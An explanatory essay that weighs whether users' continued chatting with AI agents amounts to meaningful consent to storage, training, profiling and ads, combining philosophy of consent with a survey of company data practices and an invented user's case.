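# Is continuing to talk to an AI agent meaningful consent to its data use and influence?

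## What is consent, and what makes it meaningful?

Consent is permission to do something that would otherwise wrong the person giving it. Surgery, sex, visits to someone's home and the use of personal information all depend on it. AI agents are conversational systems, such as ChatGPT or Meta AI, that answer questions, often remember earlier chats and sometimes act through other services. The companies that run them store what people write, draw conclusions about them, and can use both to influence what they buy or think. Meta (2025) reported that its assistant had more than a billion monthly users and announced that their chats would begin to shape the ads they see.

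The usual argument that users have agreed to an AI agent's data use and influence is that they clicked a sign-up button once and then kept typing. Whether typing can count as agreement depends on what consent is, and philosophers, doctors and judges had worked out a good deal about that before chatbots existed.

### What permission changes

Philosophers call the relevant kind of consent permissive consent. Dougherty (2021), in the encyclopedia entry *Consent*, describes it by its effect, which is to release people from duties. For example, everyone has a duty to stay out of a stranger's house, but when the owner says "come in", the guest is released from that duty and entering is no longer trespass. The legal philosopher Heidi Hurd (2005) writes in *Was the Frog Prince Sexually Molested?* that consent turns a battery into a football game, and the commercial use of somebody's name into a biography.

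Chadha (2021), in *Conditional Consent*, describes the same change as waiving a right, and concludes that people can waive only the rights they have. In Chadha's example, a woman tells a friend he may use a pen that she wrongly believes is hers. She can't give him that permission, because the pen belongs to someone else. Similarly, a user who tells an AI agent about her sister's troubles may waive some of her own rights, but not her sister's.

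Permitting something is different from wanting it. *Permissive consent* (Manson, 2016) describes a woman who wants a suitor to kiss her hand but says no because a richer suitor is watching. The first suitor kisses her hand anyway, and in Manson's view he wrongs her, even though she wanted him to do it. People also often permit things they dislike because every alternative is worse. So a survey showing that users enjoy their AI agent, or even like well-chosen ads, is not by itself evidence that they have permitted anything.

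It is harder to distinguish consenting to something from merely putting up with it. A tenant who endures a neighbour's drumming for a year has not obviously given him permission to drum, since she may have thought it not worth an argument. The philosopher A. John Simmons, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consent* (1998), would say she has not, because binding consent requires an intention to consent and so to change what the other person may do. The legal scholar Peter Westen requires less. In the book that Hurd was reviewing, he counts it as consent "in fact" if a person is so indifferent that she is willing to leave the matter to others. Many users of AI agents may feel that way about advertising, and on Westen's account their indifference has some weight, though he too requires knowledge and freedom before the law treats it as permission.

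A promise binds the person who makes it, whereas consent frees the person who receives it. *Promises and Consent* (Heir, 2025) gives the example of a friend who has promised to stay for dinner until ten but gets up to leave at nine. She is breaking her promise, but her host may not lock the door to keep her there. Heir is mainly concerned with acts such as sex, for which earlier consent is never enough, and it is an open question how far the use of personal data resembles them. Still, the example shows that someone can break an agreement without having consented to the other side enforcing it however it likes.

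### Act, validity and scope

Much of the argument about AI agents comes from confusing the different things "she agreed to it" can mean. Chadha separates three requirements: there must be an act of consent, the act must be valid, and whatever the other person then does must fall within its scope.

Philosophers disagree about whether consent is a state of mind or an act. Alexander, Hurd and Westen (2016), in *Consent Does Not Require Communication*, hold that it is an attitude, which a person can have without anyone else knowing. Manson argues that to consent is to try to change another person's reasons by getting that person to recognise that you mean to change them, and that nobody can even attempt this by thought alone. The message need not arrive. If a woman leaves a note saying that her friend may take her motorbike, he has her permission whether or not he reads it. But she must have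 expressed the permission in some way, and meant it as permission. Manson compares a colonel who accidentally sends a drafted order to attack. The colonel has not given an order, even though his troops will think he has.

Both views make it hard to find consent in a chat log. On the attitude view, the user must have mentally accepted the company's use of her words. On Manson's view, she must have done something meant to allow it. A person who types a question while thinking only about the question seems to meet neither requirement.

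Valid consent comes from someone who is competent, informed enough and free enough. Manson gives the example of a woman who nods and holds out her hand for a kiss. If she does this because the man has threatened to kill her, or because he is posing as her lover, she has not given him permission, even though she behaves just as she would if her consent were valid. The British Medical Association (2024), the doctors' union, adds that patients must know they can refuse.

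"Informed enough" cannot mean fully informed. Manson calls that idea nonsense in another essay, *The Scope of Consent*, because every act has countless features that nobody has in mind. A patient can consent to a blood draw without knowing that the syringe was made in Scotland. Simmons, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, writes that deception makes consent defective, as does ignorance of crucial facts, unless the ignorance results from the person's own negligence. A company could use that exception to argue that a user who skipped its notice was negligent, so her consent still holds.

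Consenting to one thing does not mean consenting to everything related to it. *The Scope of Consent* gives the example of letting one person into the house, which does not admit his friends or allow him to kiss the host. Its more useful example is a biobank, a store of tissue samples for medical research. Donors can give broad consent that covers studies no one has yet designed, but this does not let the biobank sell their data or give it to insurers or the police. Time also limits consent. If someone agrees to a kiss and the other person goes away for twenty years, the consent has presumably lapsed, though it is hard to say when. Dougherty's book of the same title, *The Scope of Consent* (2021), concludes that the limits depend on certain evidence about how to interpret the consent, so it matters what a company showed its users and how they could be expected to understand it.

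From here on, *meaningful* consent is a real act of consent, validly given, that covers the use in question. Others use the word for validity alone. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (2024) describes meaningful consent as informed, free of coercion and undue manipulation, and given by someone able to weigh the risks, but says these conditions are widely regarded as fictional. If they are, the standard is useless because no consent could meet it. Medicine suggests a standard that ordinary people can meet, one that varies with the risk. The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, tells them in *Decision making and consent* to fit the process to the stakes, so a signature may be right for an operation, while a gesture is enough for a quick examination.

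Consent can be legally binding without being meaningful. In *O'Brien v. Cunard Steamship Co.*, an 1891 Massachusetts case, a woman joined a line of immigrants receiving smallpox vaccinations and held out her arm, not realising that she was about to be injected. The doctor had no reason to suspect this, and Hurd accepts that a court might properly clear him, but insists that he still violated her rights and has only an excuse, not a permission. Consent can also be meaningful without meeting the legal standard. Under the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *PIPEDA Fair Information Principle 3*, guidance on Canada's privacy law for businesses, organisations must generally get express consent for sensitive information. If a customer fully understood what a company would do with her health details and was glad of it, but signalled this only by continuing to use the service, her consent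 might be fully meaningful, yet the company would probably have broken the rule.

### Express, tacit, implied and hypothetical consent

*Express consent* is agreement given in words or in a sign that stands for them. For example, a friend asks to borrow a bicycle and the owner says "yes, take it".

*Tacit consent* is real agreement given by silence or inaction, where everyone understands that silence means yes. Suppose a passenger asks a full train compartment whether anyone minds an open window, waits, hears nothing and opens it. The others have agreed, because they heard the question, could easily have objected, and knew how she would take their silence. Philosophers from Locke and Hume to Simmons have debated whether people consent to a government in a similar way by continuing to live under it.

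In law, *implied consent* is consent that a court infers from a person's behaviour and the circumstances. Doctors rely on it too, such as when a patient opens her mouth so that the doctor can look at her throat. The British Medical Association says this is "not a lesser form of consent", provided the patient understands what the doctor proposes and knows that she may decline. Even then, the General Medical Council expects the doctor to explain what will happen and why, make clear that she can say no, and stop at once if she does.

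*Hypothetical consent* is what a person would have agreed to if asked. Surgeons operate on an unconscious accident victim because she would have wanted it. Simmons, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, accepts this as a genuine appeal to consent when it rests on what that particular patient would have said had she been able to speak. He thinks an appeal to what any rational person would accept is just an indirect way of claiming that the arrangement is a good one. In both cases, the patient has not actually agreed to anything. A company that defends its use of chats on the ground that most people would have said yes is making the same kind of argument, but it could ask its users, while the surgeon cannot ask an unconscious patient.

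Tacit and implied consent are both inferred from conduct, as is the consent people are said to give by continuing to talk to an AI agent. A patient opening her mouth for a throat examination is about the best example in support of this claim. She really does consent through her conduct, so the claim can't be dismissed merely because a user never said "I agree". But the patient can hardly mean anything else by opening her mouth, whereas someone who sends a message to an AI agent has another obvious purpose, which is to get an answer.

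### Collection, profiling and persuasion

People who say that continuing to talk to an AI agent is consent usually have three kinds of use in mind, and there is no reason to expect the same answer for all three.

Consent to data collection is the easiest to defend. An agent cannot answer a message it never receives, so anyone who sends one plainly allows the company to receive it and process it in order to answer. Storing the message for years or training a new model on it goes beyond that and needs a separate argument.

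Profiling, which means using data about a person to infer or predict their traits, needs or behaviour, creates information that the person never typed. Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, observe that under traditional safeguards, people learn what a company collects about them but often not what it generates. They give the example of the American retailer Target, which identified pregnant customers from purchases such as vitamins, cotton balls and unscented products. A shopper who agrees to let a store record her purchases has not obviously agreed to let it infer that she is pregnant. In *AI and My Values* (2026), a study of how people react when a language model infers their values from casual conversation, 85% of participants expressed concern about companies building profiles of those values. Their concern doesn't show that they would refuse such profiling, but it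 is evidence against assuming that people accept it when they chat.

Another doubt is whether persuasion needs permission at all. Nobody has a right never to hear a good argument, so by Chadha's reasoning about the pen, there is no right to waive. An agent that openly gives its reasons for recommending a mattress may therefore need no consent. Manipulation, however, bypasses or exploits the judgement people use to give consent, though philosophers dispute its exact definition. Some survey items in *DeliberationBench* (2026), a benchmark of how language models influence users' views, reflect the contrast. One would have chatbots draw on a user's online activity "with the permission of the user". Another would let them use her emotional cues "only if the user is informed", which requires notice but does not mention permission.

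### Ruth

We can test all this with one invented case. Ruth, who is forty-four and of sound mind, uses the free version of an AI agent. When she signed up in March, she tapped a button marked "Continue". Small print below it stated that by continuing she accepted the terms and the privacy policy. She opened neither. The terms allow the company to change them and to treat further use as acceptance.

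A woman has written to an AI agent most evenings for eight months, about letters to her landlord, recipes, and a long quarrel with her sister. The agent's memory was on from the start, and she has come to rely on not having to repeat herself.

In November, a banner appeared above the text box: "We now use your chats to show you more relevant ads. Learn more." It had a cross to close it but no button to agree or refuse. The link led to a page explaining that the company sorts users into interest groups based on their present and past chats. The page had a switch to turn this off. Neither the banner nor the page mentioned health or any effect on the agent's answers.

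The banner is close to real practice. Meta announced its own change through app notifications and email more than two months ahead, which is more warning than Ruth got. ChatGPT chooses ads for its free users based on the topic of the current conversation, as Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*. Meta and OpenAI are more careful about health than the company in Ruth's case. According to Zoltan (2026), in *Which AI Chatbots Show Ads?*, Meta leaves out topics it lists as sensitive, and OpenAI says it shows no ads near chats about personal health.

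Ruth read the sentence on the banner but did not follow the link, so she never learned of the switch. She closed the banner because it was in her way. She did not write to the company, delete anything or look for another agent, though she could have had one within minutes if she was willing to start again with something unfamiliar. It matters legally whether she lives in Ohio or in Lyon.

At ten past three the next night, she typed that she had been waking at this hour for weeks, since her employer announced redundancies, and asked what she could take for it. She had not thought about the banner since she closed it.

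## What do AI companies do with what users tell them?

Ruth let the company behind her AI agent process her message to answer it when she asked what would help her sleep. What else the company may do with the message depends on which company it is and on Ruth's plan and settings. It also depends on the date, because AI companies often revise their rules on data use.

Two studies compare the rules across companies. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) covers 28 documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, mostly as they stood in May 2025. The Stanford University researchers coded the documents by hand under headings drawn mainly from California's privacy law, and a second team member checked each person's work. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) compares ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's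 Claude, xAI's Grok and the Chinese service DeepSeek. Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, collected privacy policies, help pages, settings screens and on-screen warnings between 1 and 23 February 2026.

Both studies rely on what companies publish, so neither can show what staff and software actually do. But users have supposedly agreed to these published rules, and even finding them takes work. King's team needed six documents to piece together how OpenAI treats chats, and at nearly every company they found practices on secondary pages that the main privacy policy left out. Overall, Christakis found "structural opacity", not abuse.

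### Storage, screening and human review

If Ruth's agent had been ChatGPT, OpenAI would have saved her message with the rest of the conversation. King and colleagues list OpenAI, Amazon and Meta as companies that keep chats indefinitely. If she had used a temporary chat, which doesn't appear in her history, OpenAI could still have kept a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. Google kept Gemini chats for 18 months by default, and users could change this to three or 36 months. Meta didn't specify a period. It told users that it keeps information "as long as we need it to provide our Products", to comply with the law, or to protect its own or others' interests.

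Software also screens messages for abuse and danger. Anthropic has published an unusually detailed account of how it does this, which Christakis summarises. Classifiers, which are versions of Claude trained to recognise particular kinds of content, monitor conversations as they happen. They might well flag a question sent at three in the morning about what to take. Another technique summarises a user's conversations across the whole account, so that staff can spot patterns that no single chat would reveal. Anthropic may pass a flagged conversation to a human reviewer and keep it for up to two years. It may keep the classifier's score, a number recording why the conversation was flagged, for up to seven.

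All five companies in Christakis's study reserve the right to let people read chats, whether to investigate misuse, check quality or help with a support request. Google advises Gemini users not to type anything they "wouldn't want a reviewer to see", and Christakis found no equally direct warning from the other four. Google also separates a chat from the user's account before a reviewer reads it, then keeps the reviewed copy for up to three years, even if the user deletes her Gemini history.

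So a user who changes her mind and deletes everything may not have withdrawn all her data, and she can't find out whether a reviewer ever picked one of her chats. Removing her name from the copy gives her only limited protection. King and colleagues cite journalists who interviewed contract workers reviewing chats for Meta. The workers said they routinely saw identifying details, and the journalists identified at least one person from the chats they obtained. Eight months of Ruth's messages about her landlord, her sister and her job would probably identify her to anyone who knew her.

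### Training

Companies train models by adjusting them to fit large amounts of text, and users' conversations are a valuable source. King and colleagues found that all six developers appeared to train on consumers' chats by default, that is, unless the user acts to stop it. The evidence was uneven; Amazon's privacy policy, for example, did not mention the subject, so the researchers relied on a notice inside its chatbot, Nova. Christakis reached the same conclusion about the industry, although for DeepSeek he found only a statement that it may train on chats and that users may object. He found no clear account of DeepSeek's default or of where to find the setting.

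The companies treat business customers differently. OpenAI, for example, does not train on chats from its business, enterprise and education plans by default. King and colleagues describe the result as a two-tier system, in which paying organisations get privacy automatically while ordinary users have to ask for it. The same model can serve a law firm without learning from the firm's messages, so it would be wrong to argue that Ruth must have accepted training because the service could not work without it.

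OpenAI users who know about the setting can easily keep their chats out of training by turning off a switch labelled "Improve the model for everyone", and they keep their chat history and all their features. Christakis treats this as a benchmark for the industry, though King and colleagues object to the label, which they think makes people feel guilty for saying no. The choice covers only new conversations. A company can't reliably remove the influence of old ones from a model it has already trained, and most companies still use chats for safety work even when users opt out.

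Opting out of training has an exception that a careful user could easily miss. ChatGPT shows thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under its replies. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, pressing either one allows the company to train on the entire conversation, even if the user has opted out. OpenAI still had this rule in June 2026. Christakis found the same rule at Grok, where the opt-out screen did not mention it. Anthropic also stores the whole related conversation when a user presses one of these buttons. A company has reason to want the text, since a thumbs-up is of little use to an engineer who can't see what it refers to. But if Ruth pressed the button because a recipe had turned out well, she would have meant that the recipe was good, and it is hard to interpret that as a decision to reverse her earlier, explicit refusal.

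Anthropic made a larger change to its policy. Until September 2025, it did not train on consumers' chats unless they gave feedback. It then asked existing users to accept new terms by 28 September, on a screen where the training switch was already turned on. Users who left it on also agreed that Anthropic may keep their data in its back-end systems for up to five years, compared with 30 days for those who switch it off, although deleting a conversation overrides the five-year period. Christakis credits Anthropic with presenting the choice to both existing and new users, but he objects that it combines the decisions about training and storage, and that users may not notice the one about storage.

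Under the same change, if a user accepted the new terms and later reopened an old conversation, her current training setting applied to it. Words she had typed under the earlier promise could become training material because she resumed the conversation.

Gemini's "Keep Activity" setting controls both whether Google saves a user's chats and whether it may use them to improve its models, so a user who turns it off to refuse training can no longer go back to earlier conversations. Google still keeps new ones for up to 72 hours. X, the social network that shares an owner with Grok, lets users opt out of training. But terms that took effect on 15 January 2026 also give X a licence to use prompts and replies "for any purpose", and Christakis thinks the licence undercuts the opt-out.

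Models can evidently memorise text and repeat it, so a model that learns from Ruth's message might repeat it to someone else. Researchers at Stanford and Yale showed in early 2026 that they could get Gemini 2.5 to reproduce about 77% of the first Harry Potter novel. But they already had the book and could feed the model its opening words, whereas a stranger looking for Ruth's chat would have nothing to start from. There appear to be few publicly documented cases of a mainstream chatbot repeating somebody's private conversation. Christakis also asked each of the five chatbots how likely it was that an unpublished idea would leak to other users. All five replied that the risk was very low or negligible, then recommended precautions such as opting out or leaving out real names. Chatbots are unreliable about their own workings, so these replies are poor evidence of the risk, though they do indicate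 what a user might hear if she asks.

### Memory and sharing

According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the agent's memory can draw on past chats, saved memories, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region. King and colleagues found that OpenAI and Microsoft both turned personalisation on by default. Someone like Ruth mostly welcomes this, but it also means the company has already sorted her chats for lasting facts about her, which makes them useful for other purposes. In *Your Year with ChatGPT*, a help page for an annual summary, OpenAI tells users that it may train on saved memories as well as chats if the training setting is on.

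The message may also leave the company. All five services in Christakis's study promise not to sell users' data, and he regards the promises as genuine. But the services do share data with vendors that host it, provide customer support or check it for safety. He doesn't object to this, and points out that sending chats to an outside safety auditor can protect users. He criticises companies for listing vague categories such as "service providers" without saying which of them can read the text. Some sharing goes beyond these vendors. Gemini, for example, can pass a user's location to Google Maps, which then handles it under Google's general privacy policy.

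A promise about conversations may also leave out other kinds of data. The Keyword, citing the trade publication Adweek, reported that OpenAI had turned on marketing cookies by default for free users and was sharing cookie and device identifiers with marketing partners. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company does not share conversations with advertisers. Both statements can be true, because an identifier can link a browser to a ChatGPT user without revealing what that person wrote. Trackers on AI companies' websites have led to lawsuits in the United States.

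### Meta's change of December 2025

Meta went furthest in treating continued use as acceptance. On 1 October 2025 it announced that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with its AI features to choose the posts and ads they saw on its apps. In the company's example, someone who chatted with Meta AI about hiking might start to see hiking groups, friends' posts about trails and ads for boots, as if she had liked a hiking page. Meta presented the chats as one more signal of interest among the many it already used.

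Users could still adjust their ad preferences, but they could not exclude their AI chats from the system. The only way to refuse was to stop using the AI. Meta promised not to show ads based on conversations about religion, sexual orientation, politics, health, racial or ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or trade union membership. The change did not apply in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea when it took effect.

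Thirty-six organisations objected and asked the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, to step in. Their objection has force even though Meta's warning was long and fairly clear. A user who disliked the notice but kept asking Meta AI for recipes behaved exactly like one who approved of it or never saw it. Meta could not tell these users apart because it had given them no separate way to agree or object. The regional exceptions also suggest that the service can run without using chats this way.

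### How advertising came to ChatGPT

In May 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling" and described advertising as a last resort. OpenAI announced a test of ads on 16 January 2026 and started it in the United States on 9 February. Money was part of the reason. Christakis cites reports that the company lost close to $8 billion in 2025 and that only about 5% of its roughly 800 million weekly users paid for a subscription. The first advertisers had to commit at least $200,000 each, so they were mostly large brands such as Ford and Expedia.

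The test grew quickly. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) announced on 18 August that ads would reach 31 European countries the following week. By the end of that month, advertising was bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, from 21 October, reports totals of 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers.

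ChatGPT shows labeled ads below its replies to adults on the Free plan and on Go, the cheapest paid plan. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes how OpenAI picks them. Software turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent its meaning, and uses them to find ads that might match. A language model then interprets the chat and nominates candidate ads. According to Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026), the candidates then enter an auction, where their ranking depends on relevance as well as advertisers' bids.

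All of this runs separately from the system that writes the reply, and OpenAI says ads do not influence answers. It also says advertisers see only totals such as views and clicks, not chats, memories or names. If so, an advertiser never learns that Ruth can't sleep. But OpenAI's system still has to analyze what she wrote to decide which ads to show her, so the company uses her words for advertising even if it never shares them.

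How much of her history OpenAI uses depends on a setting. With personalisation off, it uses the current conversation and basic facts such as her general location and language. With personalisation on, it also uses past chats, memory and the ads she has clicked or hidden, according to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*. Christakis found that personalisation was on by default in the American test. Pogorelec reports that OpenAI will ask users to opt in before it personalises their ads. Pogorelec's article does not name the region, but PPC Land's *ChatGPT Free and Go users in Europe face ads* connects the prompt to the European rollout. In late October, OpenAI was not yet offering personalised ads in the European Economic Area or Switzerland.

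*ChatGPT-Werbung* (Cornelißen, 2026) sets out the legal grounds for advertising in OpenAI's European privacy policy. Personalised ads require consent. For ads based on the current chat, location, time of day and type of device, OpenAI relies on "legitimate interest", which doesn't require consent but obliges a company to weigh its interest against the user's. In Lyon, OpenAI would therefore not claim that Ruth had agreed to the second kind of ad just by typing. In Ohio, it could start using her past chats without asking her, and she would have to find the switch to stop it.

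She might have seen no ad that night, because OpenAI's rules bar ads near chats about health. But that rule covers where an ad appears, and it is less clear whether her health chat could affect the ads she sees the next evening, when she asks for a recipe and the system can look back at earlier chats. Christakis found no explicit commitment to keep sensitive data out of profiling in general, and OpenAI lists past chats among its signals without stating an exception for those about health.

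Not every company has followed. During the 2026 Super Bowl, Anthropic advertised Claude as ad-free, though it said it would explain its reasons if it ever had to reconsider. The head of Google DeepMind said in January that Google had "no plans whatsoever" for ads in Gemini. Elon Musk, however, told advertisers in August 2025 that he planned to bring ads to Grok.

### Reasons and controls

AI companies say they train on real conversations because it makes models more accurate, more capable and safer. They screen and store chats to catch abuse. OpenAI argues that ads pay for free access, a point Altman made when he accused Anthropic of selling "an expensive product to rich people".

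The argument about access matters because many people who use ChatGPT could not afford a subscription. But it does not show that they have consented to the ads, and OpenAI could ask them. The safety justification for screening chats can't depend on users' permission, because a company looking for threats of violence can hardly let the people making them opt out. OpenAI already lets anyone keep their chats out of training for free, which suggests that it can improve its models without every user's chats.

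OpenAI offers more ways to refuse ads than Meta did. A user can turn off personalisation, clear the data used for ads, or dismiss a particular ad. To avoid ads entirely, she can pay for Plus or Pro, or stay on the Free plan and choose "Reduce message limits", which gives her fewer messages and removes tools such as image generation. For conversations about health, Christakis would go further and have companies offer a "Sealed Mode" with no ads or training. The existing controls give users who know about them a real choice over several of these uses, but much less choice to someone like Ruth, who closes a banner and never opens the settings.

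The table lists the main uses, as described in the two studies and on the companies' pages. The entries for Gemini and Grok date from February 2026.

| Use of the conversation | Default | How to refuse | What refusing costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, ChatGPT | On | Turn off "Improve the model for everyone", or use a temporary chat | Nothing for the switch, but a thumbs-up or thumbs-down overrides it |
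| Training, Claude | On since September 2025 | Turn off "Help Improve Claude", or use an incognito chat | No stated cost for the switch; storage stays at 30 days |
| Training, Gemini | On while "Keep Activity" is on | Turn off "Keep Activity", or use a temporary chat | Saved conversations |
| Training, Grok | On | Change the privacy setting, or use a private chat | Nothing for the setting, but a thumbs-up or thumbs-down overrides it |
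| Training, Meta AI | On | No clear route in May 2025 | – |
| Human review, all five services in Christakis's study | Possible for any chat | No setting rules it out completely | – |
| Memory, ChatGPT | On | Change the memory settings, or use a temporary chat | Having to repeat oneself |
| Ads chosen from the current chat, ChatGPT Free plan | On where ads are available | Choose the ad-free setting, or pay for Plus or Pro | Fewer messages and tools, or a subscription |
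| Ads chosen from past chats, ChatGPT in the United States | On | Turn off personalisation | Nothing, but other ads still appear |
| Ads chosen from past chats, ChatGPT in the European Economic Area | Off; not yet offered in October 2026 | Decline when asked | Nothing, but other ads still appear |
| Ads and posts chosen from chats with Meta AI | On from 16 December 2025, outside the excluded regions | Stop using Meta AI | The service itself |

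## When does carrying on count as consenting?

Meta treated people who kept using its AI after the notice about advertising as having accepted the change. John Locke made the same kind of argument in the seventeenth century to explain why people who have never sworn allegiance to a government must still obey its laws. Philosophers have criticised the argument ever since, but mostly as it applies to governments. People are born under a government but have to start using an app, so some of the objections are weaker when applied to Meta AI and others are stronger.

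### Locke's highway and Hume's ship

According to Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), a free person can become subject to a government only by her own consent. Few people give that consent in words, so Locke says that anyone who enjoys any part of a country's territory gives it tacitly. Owning land there, lodging for a week, or "barely travelling freely on the highway" all count, and ultimately so does merely being in the country.

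Locke's reason was that the people who founded the state put their land under its authority, so anyone who later enjoys the land accepts that condition. An AI company can similarly argue that it owns the service and offers it on certain terms, which anyone who uses the service accepts. But Locke also set a limit that companies rarely mention. The obligation created by tacit consent "begins and ends with the enjoyment", so a traveller who leaves the country owes it nothing more. By that rule, a user's permission would end when she quit. Google would need some other justification for keeping reviewed Gemini chats after a user has deleted her history.

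In *Of the Original Contract*, Hume made two replies to Locke. First, people can consent tacitly only if they think the matter depends on their choice, and most people believe they owe allegiance to their government by birth. Second, they need a real alternative, and a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages can't simply move abroad. Hume writes that saying the peasant consents by staying is like saying a man consents to a captain's rule by remaining on a ship, even though others carried him aboard while he slept and he could leave only by leaping into the ocean.

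The ship is a poor comparison for an AI agent, because Ruth was awake when she signed up and can leave by closing a window. She is closer to Hume's example of the "truest tacit consent", a foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its ruler and its laws. But Ruth had not opened the terms before she started using the agent, and Hume doesn't consider what happens if the laws change afterwards.

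His point about choice is more troublesome for the company. The banner Ruth saw began "We now use your chats", which is how a company announces a decision it has already made, so a reader has little reason to think the matter depends on her.

### Silence in the boardroom

Silence can amount to consent in the right setting, and Simmons (1979) describes one in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*. At the end of a board meeting, Chairman Jones announces that the next meeting will be on Tuesday at eight instead of the usual Thursday, and that attendance will be mandatory. He asks for objections, and nobody speaks. By staying silent, the members give him a right he doesn't normally have, to move the meeting, and take on an obligation to attend. Simmons insists that this consent is as strong as any other. The word "tacit" describes how the members expressed their consent, which they could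 also have expressed by shouting "aye".

He thinks silence has this effect only under five conditions:

1. It is perfectly clear that the situation calls for consent, and the person is aware of this.
2. There is a definite and reasonably long period for objecting, and the person knows how to object.
3. The person knows when that period ends.
4. The accepted way of objecting is reasonable and fairly easy to carry out.
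5. Objecting does not have extremely harmful consequences for the person.

The first three conditions rule out silence that comes from misunderstanding. Without them, a board member might have said nothing because she didn't realise that Jones wanted an answer, didn't know the procedure, or thought she could still object tomorrow. The fourth condition fails if board tradition lets members object only by turning a perfect back handspring. The fifth fails if Jones is also the local magistrate and imprisons anyone who disagrees. Both would fail if members had to cut off an arm to object.

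Simmons admits he can't draw the lines sharply, but he gives some guidance. Members who stay quiet because Jones makes them nervous, or because they fear he won't give them a lift to the station, have still consented. If they could object only by resigning and giving up their company benefits, their silence would not count as consent. The period for objecting can also be informal; in the boardroom it lasts only until Jones moves on.

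Simmons concludes that very few people have ever consented to their government, because hardly anyone has put the question to them in this way.

### Obligations without consent

To explain where Locke went wrong, Simmons distinguishes signs of consent, which express a person's intention to consent, from acts that merely "imply consent" without any such intention. This distinction is useful for thinking about AI agents. An act can imply consent in three ways. It may show that the person would have agreed if asked. It may be pointless unless the person is ready to agree, as when someone lectures people at length on how idiotic it would be to refuse. Or it may create the same obligation that consent would have created. For example, someone who joins a baseball game ought to accept the umpire's decisions, even if he did nothing that anyone could call agreeing to them.

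Ruth had no reason to send the message about her sleep unless she was willing to let the company process it, so she was committed to at least that. But she could sensibly have sent it while unwilling to see ads based on it.

The baseball player's obligation rests on fairness, and Simmons thinks that if Locke's travellers have an obligation, it rests on fairness too. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, followed by John Rawls, turned this idea into a principle. In Rawls's version, people who accept the benefits of a fair cooperative scheme must do their part in it, because others have given something up to provide them. In one of Simmons's examples, nine friends collect old newspapers to raise money for their softball team. If one of them plays but never helps collect, he treats the others unfairly, whether or not he agreed to help.

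For some uses of chats, this may be a better argument than consent. Users' chats help improve the models and ads help pay for free access, so someone who enjoys the results and contributes nothing looks a little like the ninth friend. But a company making this argument would have to show that it shares the burdens fairly, which is difficult when its business customers get the same models without contributing their chats. In Hart's version, the participants owe this duty to one another, and it isn't obvious that they owe it to a firm that profits from the scheme. Even if Ruth did owe a contribution, the company would not automatically be entitled to take it. OpenAI evidently doesn't regard training data as something its users owe, since it lets them opt out for free.

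### Consenting without meaning to

For Simmons, a person can consent insincerely but never unintentionally. *Joseph Raz’s criticisms of Simmons’ definition of consent* sets out the less demanding definition that Raz gave in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Raz defines consent as any behaviour that a person undertakes believing three things: that it will change what someone else may or must do, that it will do so because she acts with this belief, and that observers will understand it that way. His example is a park with a notice that everyone who enters must follow certain rules. Visitors who hold these three beliefs consent to the rules by walking through the gate, even though they go in to enjoy themselves and have no particular aim of taking on obligations.

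Raz's account removes one obstacle for the company, because Ruth could have consented even though her purpose was to get some sleep. She probably didn't need to be thinking about the terms either, since someone who walks through the park every morning still believes that the rules apply to her even when she is thinking about breakfast.

But she does need to believe that typing gives the company permission, which is different from believing that the company will use her chats. A shopper who notices a security camera expects the shop to film her, but she needn't think that she authorised the filming by walking in. Ruth had read that the company was using chats to choose ads. Nothing in that sentence suggested that the company needed her permission, or that her next message would give it. On Raz's definition, Ruth has probably not consented, though a user who had read and understood a notice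 saying that further messages meant agreement might well have.

Edward, in *Unintentional Consent*, drops the requirement of belief as well. He changes the boardroom example so that one member is daydreaming when Jones makes his announcement. She could have listened but didn't, and she is silent when he invites objections. Edward sees nothing strange in her colleagues later telling her that she consented by not objecting and so has to attend. Instead of requiring intention, he suggests requiring that people be responsible for giving the sign of consent. The daydreamer is responsible because it was her job to pay attention.

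Edward also imagines that people who join the board sign a contract saying that silence will count as consent whenever the chairman has made a proposal clearly and invited objections, whatever the silent member was thinking. He asks why, if they can change their rights by signing, they can't also make it possible to consent unintentionally later. The argument fits Ruth's terms closely, because when she tapped "Continue" in March, she accepted terms under which further use would count as agreement to changes.

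This is a serious argument, but it doesn't fully support the company's case. Edward's contract applies only when the chairman has spoken clearly and asked for objections, and the company did not ask for any. A board member also has a duty to listen to her chairman, but a customer has no duty to read a banner. Edward accepts that some things, such as political obedience, may be too serious to agree to by accident. It would be reasonable to include the use of somebody's health worries in that group, but not the date of a meeting. He may also be right that the daydreamer must attend but wrong about why. Perhaps she must attend because it would be unfair to her colleagues if she benefited from her own inattention. She would then be bound without having consented, like Simmons's baseball player.

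A lawyer might accept that consent has to be real but ask who must prove it. Davis (2017) defends Locke this way in *Locke, Simmons, and Consent*, interpreting tacit consent as a reasonable but rebuttable presumption that a person has actually consented. If a traveller uses the highways for years without complaint, we may assume he accepts the laws until he gives us reason to think otherwise. Davis acknowledges that this version of Locke's theory fails all four tests that philosophers commonly apply to theories of political obligation, but he considers it plausible and concludes that the tests are too strict.

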